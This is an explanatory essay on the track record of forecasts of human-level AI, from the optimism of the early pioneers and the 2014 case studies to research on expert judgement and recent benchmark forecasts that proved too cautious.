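Luke Muehlhauser, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, examined a later version of the list with 65 forecasts by individuals. About 70 per cent came from three sources: the first AI scientists (5), a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012 (23). The people who compiled the list had ties to the futurists, and Muehlhauser thought that compilers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

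Muehlhauser's review lists only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

Armstrong and Sotala called hardware-based predictions "Moore's law hence AI" and objected that the people making them often failed to show that no new ideas would be needed. They cited Nick Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example, although he discussed where the software would come from. They gave no separate results for hardware forecasts, and many other predictions in their database rested only on the author's feelings. The database therefore cannot show whether hardware forecasts did better or worse than others.

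### How optimistic the pioneers were

Muehlhauser tested the common view that AI researchers have always promised too much. He concluded that the hype was greatest between 1956 and about 1973, and that people often exaggerate how much hype there was even then.

Some early forecasts matched their reputation for boldness. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. His reasoning was partly about hardware. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to a baby's intelligence would mostly be a matter of spending more. His dates were wrong, but developers later improved language models largely by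 making them bigger.

Other famous examples are weaker. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is plausible because the article made other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser also thinks people misread Herbert Simon's 1960 claim about machines doing any work a man can do, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual and face-to-face jobs. This is only a partial defence. People can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines can also do, so Simon was still claiming that machines would be able to do any job.

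Some prominent researchers were sceptical. In 1963 Claude Shannon wrote that simulated neural networks had at most a few thousand cells, compared with the brain's ten billion, and that even with ten billion circuit elements nobody would know how to connect them. He expected no spectacular results from this approach for a decade or two, unless neuroscience made a breakthrough. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long.

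By 1977 McCarthy said that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years. He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, which fits his opinion that AI lacked ideas rather than computing power. When investment in expert systems boomed in the 1980s, senior AI researchers warned of an "AI winter" if the public expected too much.

Public statements are an uncertain guide to what researchers believed. Grace says they tend to be more optimistic than survey answers, but researchers could also have reasons to sound cautious. In June 1972 Michie and nine others met in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate about the effects on society, and that they were partly responding to threats to their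 funding.

### The case studies of 2014

Armstrong and Sotala returned to the subject with ÓhÉigeartaigh in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which examined five predictions in detail and tried to judge each one by what people could have known at the time.

By that standard, the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 looked reliable. Its authors had built computers and programs, had a record of solving hard problems, and divided the task into sensible parts. But Armstrong and colleagues noticed that expecting human-level AI from the computers of the time tacitly assumed that most of the brain's processing was wasted. The IBM 701, which one of the proposal's authors had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, about a fourteen-thousandth of what Turing thought a machine would need for his test. The assumption wasn't obviously wrong in 1955, but no method found since has come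 close to working on so small a machine.

Armstrong and colleagues called Hubert Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient", although he had no background in AI. He had foreseen that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and had stressed how much language depends on context. They concluded that an observer at the time would reasonably, but wrongly, have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus. Two years later, Muehlhauser also found Dreyfus largely correct.

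Both verdicts predate large language models, and whether they still hold depends on what Dreyfus meant by a digital computer. Muehlhauser took him to mean one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time, and on that reading Dreyfus's main claims still look right. But Dreyfus also ruled out parallel digital machines, which have since learned to handle ambiguous language.

Ray Kurzweil's case shows why forecasters should not mark their own work. He scored 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers who assessed the 2009 predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* judged fewer than half to be true or mostly true. Armstrong and colleagues still considered this surprisingly good for forecasts made ten years ahead, but thought his inaccurate self-assessment cast some doubt on his later predictions.

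### Why experts' intuition is weak here

Armstrong and colleagues, drawing on psychological research by James Shanteau and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, report that the reliability of expert judgement depends more on the nature of the task than on the quality of the expert. Experts do well when a problem is fairly predictable, when they face it repeatedly, and when they soon learn whether they were right. Their performance falls sharply when feedback is late or missing.

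A weather forecaster makes hundreds of predictions a year and can check each one the next day. A respondent to Michie's poll who answered "fifty years" had to wait until 2022 to check the prediction, and could not use the result to improve another forecast of the same event.

The same conditions explain why hardware forecasts have a mixed record. The table applies them to the two steps of a typical hardware argument.

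| Condition that helps experts | Forecasting the price of computing | Judging how much computing intelligence needs |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is predictable | Prices followed a fairly steady trend for decades | The answer depends on methods nobody has found |
| The task is repeated | New chips appear every year | Human-level AI arrives for the first time only once |
| Feedback is quick | A year or two | Possibly decades |
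| Experts agree on what they are judging | Largely | They define intelligence in different ways |

Moravec was good at predicting computer hardware but much worse at predicting what computers would do. Armstrong and colleagues point out that using Moore's Law to predict when AI will arrive still relies on an expert's opinion that a certain amount of computing will be enough, however solid the trend in chips.

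Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala call work that needs only effort and money "grind", and work that needs new ideas "insight". Grind is fairly predictable because the efforts of many engineers average out. Insight is hard to predict, and mathematicians, for instance, seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous open problem. Hardware forecasts usually treat AI as grind, so they are only as good as the argument that no major insight is missing.

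Experts can improve their chances of being right by breaking the problem into parts, writing down a model and making short-term predictions to test it. Ajeya Cotra did the first two in her forecast, so later researchers could find that her estimate of algorithmic progress was too low, which they could not have done if she had given only a date.

Even the best models remain largely untested. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, meaning whether events that a forecaster calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. That check requires many settled predictions, and each forecaster's date for the arrival of AGI will provide only one. Sarma and colleagues also say that few independent teams build such models and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones.

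### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasts of test scores can be checked quickly, and several recent ones underestimated AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best results AI would achieve by June 2022. They expected 12.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the result was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5 per cent. They overestimated AI's performance at recognising images altered to fool it.

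The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of short-term forecasting. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

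These misses weaken the case for relying on general forecasting skill. Sarma and colleagues caution that accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away, and in the tournament it did not carry over even to a mathematics contest three years away. The misses don't show that the surveys' dates for human-level AI are too late, because a machine can excel at tests long before it can do most people's jobs.
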